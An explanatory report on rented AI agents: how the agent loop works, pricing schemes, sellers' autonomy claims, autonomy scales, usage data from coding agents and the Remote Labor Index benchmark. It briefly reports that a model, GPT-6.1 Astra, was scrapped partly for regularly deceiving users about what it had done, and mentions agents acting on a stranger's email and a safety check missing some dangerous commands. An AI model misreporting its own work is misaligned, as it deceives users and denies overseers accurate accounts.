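# AI agents for hire: what commercial claims of autonomy have and have not delivered

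## What a rented AI agent is and what its sellers promise

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that works in a loop toward a goal, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's database. Companies have offered such agents to the public since 2023. By late 2026 they ranged from free personal assistants to software that its sellers call an employee and price against a salary. Buyers mostly rent the agent, which runs on someone else's computers, and pay by the month, by usage or by result.

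Sellers advertise autonomy above all. They say an agent does a job itself, unlike a chatbot, which helps a person do it.

### One errand, step by step

Suppose a traveller types, "Move my Thursday flight to Friday morning, and don't spend more than $150 extra." A language model can't do this alone because it only produces text. The software around it, which engineers call the scaffold, carries out the actions. It sends the model the goal, a list of tools with a description of each, and anything it has stored about the traveller, such as a dislike of connections.

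The model answers with a tool call, a short structured request for one action. The first call is to search the inbox for the booking confirmation. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the text in front of the model. Once it has the booking number, the model calls a tool to look up the airline's Friday flights. There are two, one at 7:10 for $90 and one at 10:40 for $170. The later flight exceeds the limit, so the model calls the tool that moves the booking to the 7:10. The airline's site returns a confirmation. The model then writes a closing message to the traveller without calling another tool, which ends the loop.

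The basic design involves little more than this, and *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers first published in December 2024 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says the implementation is often straightforward. An agent stops when it finishes, but it may also pause at a checkpoint or when something blocks it, and developers commonly cap the number of turns so that it can't run forever. The guide puts the most emphasis on checking real results at each step. In the flight example, if the payment page hangs, an agent that assumes the payment failed and tries again may pay twice, while one that assumes it succeeded may leave the traveller with a Thursday seat. Looking up the booking would show what happened and take only one more tool call. Such errors can compound because later steps build on earlier ones.

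Two products that use the same model can perform quite differently because of their scaffolds. When Anthropic's engineers were building a coding agent, for example, the model kept making mistakes with file locations after it had moved to another folder. The engineers changed the tool to require the full location every time, and the mistakes stopped, with no change to the model.

An agent running this loop may or may not ask before it spends the $90, depending on its granted autonomy. Granted autonomy is what the user or buyer lets the agent do without asking, as distinct from what it is able to do.

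### Chatbots, scripts and agent washing

Given the same request, a plain chatbot would explain how to change a flight and leave the traveller to do it. Scripted office automation, which companies have used for years under the name robotic process automation, could make the change. But a programmer has to specify every step in advance, and the script fails when the airline redesigns its page or an unforeseen case comes up.

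Many products fall somewhere in between. Anthropic's guide distinguishes workflows, in which a language model does some of the steps but ordinary code sets their order, from agents, in which the model decides what to do next and which tool to use. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where they are more predictable, and advises developers to choose the simplest solution that works, which may involve no agent at all. A company that changes thousands of flights a day under fixed rules might do better with a workflow.

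The market research firm Gartner (2025) uses the term "agent washing" for rebranding existing assistants, chatbots and scripted automation as agents when they lack substantial agent capabilities. In June 2025 it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents were real agent vendors, which is 6.5% or less if "thousands" means at least two thousand. In a Gartner poll of 3,412 webinar attendees that January, 19% said their organisation had already invested significantly in agents, and another 42% said it had invested conservatively.

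The figure of 130 calls for some caution because Gartner's announcement gives no criteria for a real agent and names none of the 130. The estimate also predates every always-on product of 2026. People also disagree in good faith about what counts as an agent. Some of Anthropic's customers reserve the word for systems that work independently over long periods, while others apply it to software that follows a set path. Still, a buyer in 2025 could not take the word "agent" as evidence of what a product could do, and some sellers have since faced legal action over their claims. Gartner advised using agents for work that needs decisions, automation for routine work, and assistants for looking things up.

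### From AutoGPT to the always-on agents

The idea reached the public with AutoGPT, a free program that the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023. It ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop and let the model choose its own next steps, and the project page described it as an attempt to make GPT-4 "fully autonomous". A year later the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, an agent for writing software. In early 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which used websites through a browser, and Deep Research, which searched the web and wrote reports. Manus, a general-purpose agent from a start-up, launched that March. In July OpenAI combined its two products into ChatGPT agent, which could also run code and produce spreadsheets and presentations, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*. OpenClaw, a free agent that people run on their own machines,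 followed in November 2025. The products of 2026 are always-on, meaning that they keep running between requests and can start work without a prompt. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots were both available by the end of September, Anthropic's Claude Duet followed in October and Perplexity's Teammates in November.

*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an article in the newsletter Platformer, describes the journalist Casey Newton's trial of a dot, an always-on agent. It declined a radio request that clashed with his calendar, drafted an email to a lawyer about a holiday policy and answered a bookkeeper's questions. To help fill in an insurance broker's form, it found the lease, searched city websites and checked budget documents. Newton thought it highly capable but called his testing limited.

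### Ways of renting

Most of the leading personal agents come with a monthly subscription. When OpenAI launched its always-on agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026, each subscriber to the $200-a-month Pro plan got one (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). Subscribers to the $20 Plus plan got none. Asked why, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) that the feature needs a lot of computing and that starting small would help the company and its users learn how people use it. On 2 December, nine weeks after the launch, OpenAI credited more efficient models as it extended dots to Plus at no extra charge, which lowered the minimum price of access from $200 to $20 a month.

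Its rivals price their agents differently. Teammates comes with Perplexity's $200-a-month Max plan and gives each agent its own desktop and browser, according to Kanchwala in *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates', Always-On AI Agents For Work*. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* describes Duet as a research preview that paying subscribers can access only through a waiting list. Muse costs nothing up front. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* reports that Meta plans to fund it with a cut of the transactions, so Meta would earn more when its users' agents buy more.

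Businesses are more often charged per use. Each turn of the loop is another call to the model, so a long task costs the seller more than a short one, which makes a flat fee risky. Frontier's *Salesforce and monday.com Shift AI Agent Pricing Beyond Seats* (2026) found that Salesforce was selling its Agentforce agents by credits, conversations, users and resolutions (enquiries that the seller counts as settled without a human) at the same time. Monday.com, which sells project management software, charges for each human user and adds AI credits on top.

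Bills under these pricing schemes are hard to estimate from public information. Everything-PR's *AI Customer Service Pricing* (2026), a trade publication's audit, tried in November 2026 to calculate monthly bills for 25 customer service products from their public terms. It could estimate the bill at all three volumes tested for 13 products, and at none of them for nine. The products were hand-picked, so these shares can't be applied exactly to the whole market. Twenty of the 25 sellers made clear what event triggers a charge, but seven of those left out something else a buyer needs, such as the base fee or the price beyond the allowance.

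In theory, charging per result moves the risk of failure to the seller. The *Flex plan* from Unless, which sells customer-facing agents, charges €0.99 for each "outcome", with a minimum of 100 a month. A customer whose agent delivers only 40 outcomes still pays €99, or about €2.48 each. Above the minimum, the bill rises with the agent's success. If each settled enquiry counts as one outcome, an agent that settles 30% of 5,000 enquiries costs €1,485, and one that settles 70% costs €3,465. Anthropic interprets this kind of pricing as a sign that sellers are confident in their agents. It is some evidence of confidence, but its strength depends heavily on who decides whether a result has occurred.

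Some sellers market the agent as an "AI employee". By mid-2026 the phrase had reached the trade press, where *Time to hire a digital employee?* (Williams, 2026) offered readers a guide to running essential business processes "on autopilot". The clearest example of the pitch is *Hire World-Class Agent Workers*, a price page from a small seller called Agent.ceo. It lists a DevOps engineer (someone who keeps software systems running) at $180,000 a year for a human and $200 a month for an agent, and a chief technology officer at $300,000 a year for a human and the same $200 a month for an agent. Its headline comparison is between a human engineer at $150,000 a year and an agent at $2,400 a year, and the seller advertises savings of "99%+".

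That calculation is slightly off, since the seller's own yearly figures give a saving of 98.4%, but the larger problem is that it leaves out the cost of the model. Customers must bring their own subscriptions and pay for their own tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, so the $200 rents only the scaffold and the computers it runs on. The seller mentions this cost on the page but doesn't subtract it from the saving. The seller also claims the saving only for "tasks agents can handle", such as code reviews and monitoring, which fall far short of a chief technology officer's job. The agent compared with a $300,000 executive costs the same as the one compared with a $160,000 developer, so the salaries evidently play no part in setting the price and are there only for contrast.

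Open Executive, a second small seller, offers "an executive, not an assistant" for $100 to $300 a month, including model use. Customers who bring their own account with an AI company pay $50, which suggests that running the model accounts for about half the price of the cheapest plan.

OpenAI, by contrast, once seemed ready to use salaries to justify a high price. In early March 2025 the news site The Information reported that the company planned agents at three levels. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch AI agents with monthly fees up to $20,000* listed the monthly prices as $2,000 for an agent aimed at "high-income knowledge workers", $10,000 for a software developer and $20,000 for a PhD-level research assistant. The top tier would have cost $240,000 a year, about what a senior specialist earns. OpenAI expected agents to bring in 20 to 25% of its revenue.

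These were reported plans, based on what the company had told investors, not evidence of prices anyone paid. Even so, *AI Agents*, a note for executives from Harvard's D3 dated 5 March 2025, described "dramatic efficiency gains" among unnamed early adopters, though it conceded a few paragraphs later that capabilities and release dates were unclear. The most expensive plan in Forlini's September 2026 account costs $500 a month, a quarter of the price of the cheapest plan reported earlier.

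### What the sellers have claimed

Cognition announced Devin on 12 March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer". In its launch post, the company said that Devin had completed real jobs on the freelance site Upwork. It also reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the problems it attempted on SWE-bench, a collection of real faults from open-source software. This was a large advance for early 2024, but Devin still resolved fewer than one problem in seven, far less than the title "software engineer" implied.

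The most quoted forecast came from Altman (2025), who wrote in the blog post *Reflections* that OpenAI believed "we may see" the first agents "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* dates the post to 6 January 2025. Retellings tend to drop the hedge, and NDTV's own opening line had him predicting that agents "will" do so. With the "may" in place, the forecast is hard to refute outright, since a few agents in a few firms would satisfy its first half, though the second half is harder to satisfy.

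Other executives were less guarded. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* collected several of their statements a year later. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said that 2025 would be the year ChatGPT went from being very smart to doing things in the real world, like filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, spoke of a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. In March 2025 the makers of Manus presented it as the first general AI agent, and their website promised to get everything done "while you rest". OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (17 July 2025) said that ChatGPT could now handle complex tasks "from start to finish" on its own computer. One example was planning a Japanese breakfast for four and buying the ingredients. In the same post, the agent stopped to let the user log in, so it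 still needed a person for part of the work.

Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, concluded that none of what Altman, Weil and Benioff predicted happened in 2025. He made an exception for programming, where agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had become very good at multi-step tasks, but argued that nothing equivalent appeared for other work. In one of his examples, ChatGPT agent spent fourteen minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. He also quoted Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought the industry had been overpredicting and preferred to speak of the "Decade of the Agent".

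One anecdote about a menu is too little evidence to judge a whole technology, and Newport's judgement covers a single year's products, which those of 2026 have replaced. The judgement seems a fair check on the forecasts for 2025, though software firms may well have seen the material change that Altman described.

Gartner had been gloomier in June 2025, when it predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or weak risk controls. It attributed this to models that could not yet pursue complex business goals on their own or follow subtle instructions over time. In the same announcement, it expected agent use to grow despite these cancellations, with agents making at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from none in 2024.

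By late 2026, sellers were talking less about finishing tasks and more about taking on responsibilities. Perplexity designed Teammates to "take ownership of ongoing work" (Sugue, 2026, *Perplexity launches Teammates AI agents for Max users*). A user gives each one a standing role, such as watching for bug reports or researching a market. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December, OpenAI promises assistants that take on ongoing responsibilities and find ways to help "before you ask". For example, a dot might notice that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, read the shop's price-match policy and start a refund request.

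It starts that request "once you approve". Sellers say the newer agents take more initiative than ChatGPT agent did, but they also describe ways for users to keep control. Dots ask before they change a password, permanently delete data or install software, Forlini reports, and purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature need the user's approval, according to Ortiz. Perplexity's agents return their work for review. Open Executive says customers choose "what waits for your yes", and its sample screen shows an agent that has approved a marketing campaign in the owner's name but holds back a new price list for 40 customers.

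The day before OpenAI launched dots, it announced that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. This gave the company a particular reason to offer reassurance. At the launch, Altman and other executives stressed that dots would run on GPT-6 Astra, which the company considers much better aligned, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*.

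### The promises inside "autonomous"

Sellers use "autonomous" to promise several things, including that an agent works without asking permission and that it works well. A product can keep one of these promises and break another. An agent that never asks permission, for example, might still do terrible work. Each promise also requires a different kind of evidence. The example of the traveller's flight is enough to distinguish them.

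- The agent acts alone. It moves the booking and pays the $90 without asking. This depends on what the traveller and the seller allow at least as much as on the model.
- It finishes the job. A valid Friday ticket exists at the end, in a state that a paying client would accept without repairs.
- It does so every time. One changed flight makes a good demonstration, but a travel company needs the ten-thousandth to go as well as the first.
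- It keeps going. Changing a flight takes minutes. Watching fares for three weeks, or rebooking a conference's worth of speakers, means staying on course for hours or days.
- It understands what the person wanted. "Friday morning" might mean leaving in the morning or arriving in time for a meeting, and the traveller may not have noticed the ambiguity.
- It saves more work than it makes. If the traveller has to reopen the airline's site and check the date, the fare and the name on the ticket, much of the gain has gone.
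- It replaces a worker. An agent that changes flights well could still leave the travel desk with refunds, complaints and stranded passengers, and the company with the same payroll.
- People can safely leave it alone. An agent that can read an inbox and spend money can do harm with both, perhaps on the instructions of a stranger's email, and somebody then has to answer for the loss.

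## Autonomy: how much agents are allowed to do alone

An agent can "act alone" in three senses. It may be able to rebook a traveller's flight without help. The traveller may allow it to do so, which is called granted autonomy. And it may actually do so in daily use, with nobody stepping in. An agent can easily be autonomous in one sense but not another. A cautious traveller may forbid a very able agent to pay for anything, and someone who has given an agent a credit card may only ask it about the weather.

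Demonstrations mostly show what agents can do. In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Choi (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex an empty project, full access and one job, to build a design tool from scratch. Codex ran for about 25 hours without interruption and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. Choi presented this as a stress test of how long the model could reliably follow instructions. In ordinary use, by contrast, a coding agent typically runs for about a minute after a person's request before it stops.

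### Levels of granted autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They describe five levels, each named for the role left to the user. The flight errand shows how the levels differ even when the model and tools stay the same.

| Level | The user's role | The flight errand |
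|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The traveller searches for flights and makes the change. The agent summarises fares or fills in a form on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | Traveller and agent divide the steps. The agent finds the Friday flights, the traveller picks one, and the traveller can take over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads. It asks whether a late start matters more than a low fare, then acts on the answer. |
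| 4 | Approver | The agent picks the 7:10 itself and stops only when it needs a password or a yes to the $90. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent picks and pays. The traveller can read its log or switch it off. |

Feng and colleagues put Microsoft Copilot at level 1 because it stays in the background until the user calls on it. They put Operator, OpenAI's browser agent from early 2025, at level 2, and Devin at level 4. OpenAI's dots came later, but by the company's description they also belong at level 4, because they choose their own steps and need approval only for some actions.

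At Level 5, the user cannot steer the agent and can only shut it off in an emergency. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, so a seller who calls a product "fully autonomous" is probably using the phrase more loosely.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from ability, so a higher level doesn't mean a better agent. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day unsupervised.

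This also means that a score on a test of ability can't show an agent's level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues instead suggest running the agent on a set of tasks with no user involved, then adding approvals, then advice, and so on until it reaches a chosen score. The least help it needs to reach that score determines its level. This fits poorly with their own definition, which separates autonomy from ability, because how much help an agent needs depends on its ability. Still, the result could be useful to a buyer who wants to know how much attention a product will need.

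Such scales have a long history. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels, traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled work under the sea, and compares them with the levels of driving automation that now anchor regulation of self-driving cars. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, required at least level 2 of the 30 products they catalogued. (Feng is an author of both works, so this is not quite independent uptake.)

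No autonomy scale has become standard for agents, and the competing scales conflict. Another scale in *Defining AI Agents* uses "consultant" for a level 2 AI that helps only when a person calls on it. Feng and colleagues use the same word for the user at level 3, where the agent already leads. Buyers learn little from a level number in an advertisement unless the seller names the scale.

### What Anthropic saw in its own traffic

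Most of the evidence on actual use comes from companies that sell coding agents, because they can see what their customers do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026) draws on data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from its public API, which other firms use to build products on Claude. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. In the API data it could see thousands of different uses, but only one tool call at a time. It sampled 998,481 of these API calls and had Claude judge each one for risk, independence and signs that a human was involved.

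Anthropic measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suspects the fall was partly because the user base had doubled and partly because people had returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower work tasks.

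At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned this off in roughly 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

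That seems plausible, but the comparison can't separate the effect of experience from differences between users. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who use a tool that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start. They may also bring it harder tasks, which Anthropic gives as another possible reason for the extra interruptions.

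The agent also limits how long it works alone. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops), while 11% were to request approval.

The API figures cover a wider range of products. For 73% of tool calls, a human appeared able to approve or stop what the agent did. Humans had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

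Anthropic describes its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound, because in manual checks Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. But the company also acknowledges that a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, in systems Anthropic can't see, so 73% is a rough estimate that could be too high or too low. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests, and tasks with many steps count for more because the sample consists of single calls.

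All of these findings come from Anthropic's analysis of its own traffic using its own model, Claude. Claude judged how complex a task was, whether a person was present and, for Anthropic's staff, whether the work succeeded. Privacy rules kept even the researchers from inspecting most of the underlying data, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in one of its conclusions, that regulators should not require a human to approve every action. The turn lengths are the most reliable figures because they are measured by a clock and don't depend on Claude's judgement.

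### Later figures, and a new default

Data from another seller also show that most turns are short. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot's coding agent from the first week of June 2026. Most of the researchers were at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The median turn took 63 seconds, and nine in ten took less than about six and a half minutes. A small number ran for hours, which raised the mean to slightly above that figure. The paper also reports that the agent, not the user, initiated 87% of calls to the model. This share is weak evidence of independence because it follows almost entirely from the design of the agent's loop, in which one request from a person sets off several calls.

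Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* covers Claude Code in the spring of 2026 with data from outside Anthropic, though Jellyfish also sells to software teams. The median run lasted one minute, the lowest value Jellyfish's formula can give, and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. Jellyfish looked at a few of the longest runs and found that some of that time was idle. One agent was counted as working for over three hours while it waited for an automated build to finish, and another ran a check every ten minutes and produced nothing.

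How long an agent runs is also a poor measure of who decides what. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, while Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each request led to around ten actions on average, from about five for novices at the task to twelve for experts.

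OpenAI's figures show that people delegate to agents unevenly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers Codex use up to June 2026. Of the individuals who used either ChatGPT or Codex in a four-week period, fewer than 1% used Codex. About 64% of individual Codex users never had two agents running at once during the week studied, compared with 11% of users at OpenAI. The median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours a day, and employees at the 99th percentile for about 71 hours, a total that adds together the time of parallel agents. OpenAI's staff pay nothing for usage and work next to the people who build the tool, so Johnston and colleagues treat their use as a sign of what may come rather than as typical. Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in agents, found a similar gap among its customers in mid-2026. In its most engaged group, 87% had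 started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25% of users between the median and the 90th percentile.

The biggest change in how much agents were allowed to do alone in the second half of 2026 came from a seller changing its default settings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new Claude Code sessions on most individual and small-team plans stopped asking the user to approve each action from 14 August 2026. Instead, an automated check lets routine actions through and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. In late October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

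The company argued that the old prompts offered little protection, since users approved 97% of them and a quarter of interactive sessions already began with the checks switched off. The new check also has gaps. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own test, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out. By contrast, users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents, which fits the finding that people keep control of planning.

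Since August, the share of sessions that run without manual approval no longer measures trust, because many users will have granted the extra autonomy by leaving a setting unchanged.

### Agents that companies build for themselves

Coding agents are unusual because a developer can run the code and see whether it works. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) covers 26 fields. It draws on in-depth interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Of those surveyed, 86 had a system in use or on trial.

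These teams limited how much their agents could do alone. In 68% of the systems the agent ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and in 47% fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed used a fixed sequence of tasks. One insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It handles each stage by itself but can't change the order or the goal. Much of this is a workflow rather than an agent under the distinction in Anthropic's guide for developers. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sealed test environment with strict checks on the agent's output.

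Most respondents (74%) also relied on humans to judge whether the output was right. Respondents could name several methods, and 52% also used a language model as a judge, so humans did not necessarily check everything.

These percentages come from small samples, 60 answers for the step counts and 31 for the checking, and the practitioners who replied may not represent the rest. The interviews support the numbers, because the teams said they had set the limits on purpose. They couldn't get the agents to behave correctly often enough, so they restricted them to read-only access or narrow tools, or had a human approve each critical step. Respondents ranked technical performance, including reliability, as their top concern far more often than compliance or governance. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, and some of these limits have probably loosened, but the same reasoning would still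 apply to any agent whose mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

### Is there a "deployment overhang"?

Anthropic concludes from its February data that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice.

1. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% chance of success.
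2. In practice, even the longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes, and the typical one lasted 45 seconds.
3. If ability set the limit, turns should have lengthened abruptly with each new model. They lengthened smoothly.
4. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. More independence went together with better results.
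5. So "the latitude granted to models in practice lags behind what they can handle".

The five-hour and 42-minute figures are hard to compare because the first is how long the task would take a person and the second is how long Claude ran. A model that works several times faster than a person could finish a five-hour task in a 42-minute turn, so the two numbers might describe the same piece of work. Anthropic acknowledges the problem in a footnote: "We do not attempt to reason across these metrics." But the main text does so when it concludes that models are allowed less autonomy than they can handle.

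A fairer comparison would measure both sides in human hours, and the Codex data come close. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long the tasks people gave Codex would take an experienced human. In May 2026, 70% of sampled individual users made at least one request worth over an hour. The share who made at least one worth over eight hours, longer than METR's five, was 25.6%, up from 2.1% in December. These users may have made only one such request that month, and the data don't show whether Codex succeeded. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the company's summary of the paper, warns that the estimates are directional rather than exact. Even so, the gap looks much smaller in human hours than it does when minutes are compared with hours.

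The median length of a turn depends largely on what people ask for, and most requests are small. Short turns therefore may not reflect a lack of permission. An agent asked to fix a typing error, for example, can finish in 20 seconds even if it is allowed to work much longer.

The smooth trend is also weaker evidence than it seems. Jellyfish Research found that the longest turns held steady under Opus 4.6, jumped to more than 150 minutes soon after people began using Opus 4.7, and then settled near 90. That looks more like a response to a new model, although Jellyfish's sample is much smaller than Anthropic's. The experience of Anthropic's staff fits the opposite reading equally well, that the model got better and people stepped in less because they had less to correct.

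An agent that succeeds only 50% of the time might still be worth using. Suppose a task takes a person five hours, and checking the agent's attempt takes one. The person spends an hour checking and, half the time, another five hours doing the job properly, which averages three and a half hours instead of five. But this calculation holds only if the person does check, and if a failed attempt wastes nothing but time. It may justify letting a coding agent run for hours on a copy of the code, with tests at the end, but not letting an agent with the same success rate email customers.

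Some overhang probably exists in software. Anthropic reports that business customers who used auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) than others, and it does not mention a better model. Early adopters may already have been more productive, so the true effect could be smaller. Outside software, *Measuring Agents in Production* suggests otherwise. The teams it studied had limited their agents' autonomy to match the reliability they had observed, and a model's 50% score on five-hour tasks would give them little reason to change those limits.

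## Completion: whether an agent can finish paid work to a client's standard

An agent completes a job when a paying client would accept the work without further changes, even with the kind of small flaws clients often accept from a professional. For example, a company that commissions an advertisement needs a video that is the right length, in a playable format, and good enough to show customers.

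Passing an automatic test is a lower bar than meeting a client's standard. A test can check only what its writer thought of and could turn into a rule, such as whether a file opens or a program returns the right number. Even in software, where such tests are common, a project's maintainers may reject code that passes all of them. Most other paid work has no such tests, because nobody can write a rule that distinguishes, for example, a professional logo from an amateurish one.

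A good demonstration usually proves less than a test, though it tends to be more persuasive, because the seller chooses both the task and which result to show. Often there is no client to accept or reject the work. For instance, Codex spent 25 hours building a design tool that no client had ordered. Choosing the result also matters. If an agent does acceptable work on 2.5% of projects, a company that tries it on 50 has about a 72% chance of at least one success, which is enough for a video. For the same reason, a buyer can't calculate Devin's success rate on the freelance site Upwork without knowing how many jobs it tried.

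### How the Remote Labor Index works

Measuring completion requires a fixed set of paid jobs, a count of every failure, and people who judge the results as a client would. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, built the Remote Labor Index this way. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues published the first results in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Each of the index's 240 projects consists of a brief, the files needed for the job and the finished work of the professional who did it.

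The researchers recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the site, and bought 550 of their past projects for an average of $41 each. They dropped projects with missing material or with files that their viewer couldn't display, and replaced clients' names and logos with invented ones. About 40 projects came from elsewhere, mainly digital work that the researchers found online and got permission to use. Clients had paid for most of the final 240 projects.

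The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and many involve video, 3D modelling, graphic design, architecture or audio. One is a set of five short animations of a new pair of earbuds, another is a browser game in which players merge falling objects, and a third is an interactive map of world happiness scores. The professionals reported a median of 11.5 hours per project and a mean of 28.9. The median price was $200 and the mean was $632.60, and together the projects are worth $143,991.

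The choice of projects raises agents' scores in some ways and lowers them in others. The index excludes work that depends on talking to clients or belonging to a team, such as customer service, tutoring and project management, which would probably be harder for an agent. It also excludes content writing and related categories, because AI could already do many of those jobs, and back-end programming, because judges couldn't easily assess it in the viewer. The index therefore doesn't measure remote work as a whole, and it may well understate what agents can do with text and code.

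Three trained people compare each piece of agent work with the professional's, and the majority decides. They consider whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work, and the agent's version may have a minor flaw if the professional's does. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy them and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. So each judge rates the agent's work as a whole as worse than the professional's, as good, or better. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is as good or better.

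The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of their reliability because nearly all the work failed. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined everything the judges had accepted, and two of them checked a random sample of 50 comparisons and found no wrongful rejections. That sample is too small to rule out a wrongful rejection rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the top score in the first round.

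### Why agents failed in 2025

Manus had the top score, completing six of 240 projects (2.5%). It was followed by Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2.1% each), GPT-5 (1.7%), ChatGPT agent (1.3%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.8%). ChatGPT agent finished three projects, despite OpenAI's promises at its launch. The projects Manus completed were mostly small jobs, together worth $1,720, or about 1.2% of the value of the whole set.

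Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations into four overlapping groups. They found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' work, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. Typical failures included an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, drawings made of childlike shapes, robotic voice-overs, floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches, and a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

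A human freelancer would have noticed most of these problems before sending the files. Many of the failures happened because the agents could not check and fix their own work, particularly when checking meant looking around a 3D building or playing a game. The agents did better with sound, single images, text and code. They made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer from the backing music, designed Halloween advertisements, and wrote reports and interactive charts that the judges accepted.

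The set-up probably held the agents back as well. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison for the research group Epoch AI, notes that the agents had only an hour per project and little of the relevant software. Photoshop doesn't run on the Linux machines they used, so they had to use a less capable free program. Some had to produce video through a separate video model and inherited its faults, such as garbled lettering. The agents were also told not to ask questions. A freelancer could have asked about an unclear brief, although the researchers had tried to make every brief complete.

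### The rise to about 16%

In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%. The previous best was 4.17%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The top score had risen from one project in 40 to almost one in six in about nine months.

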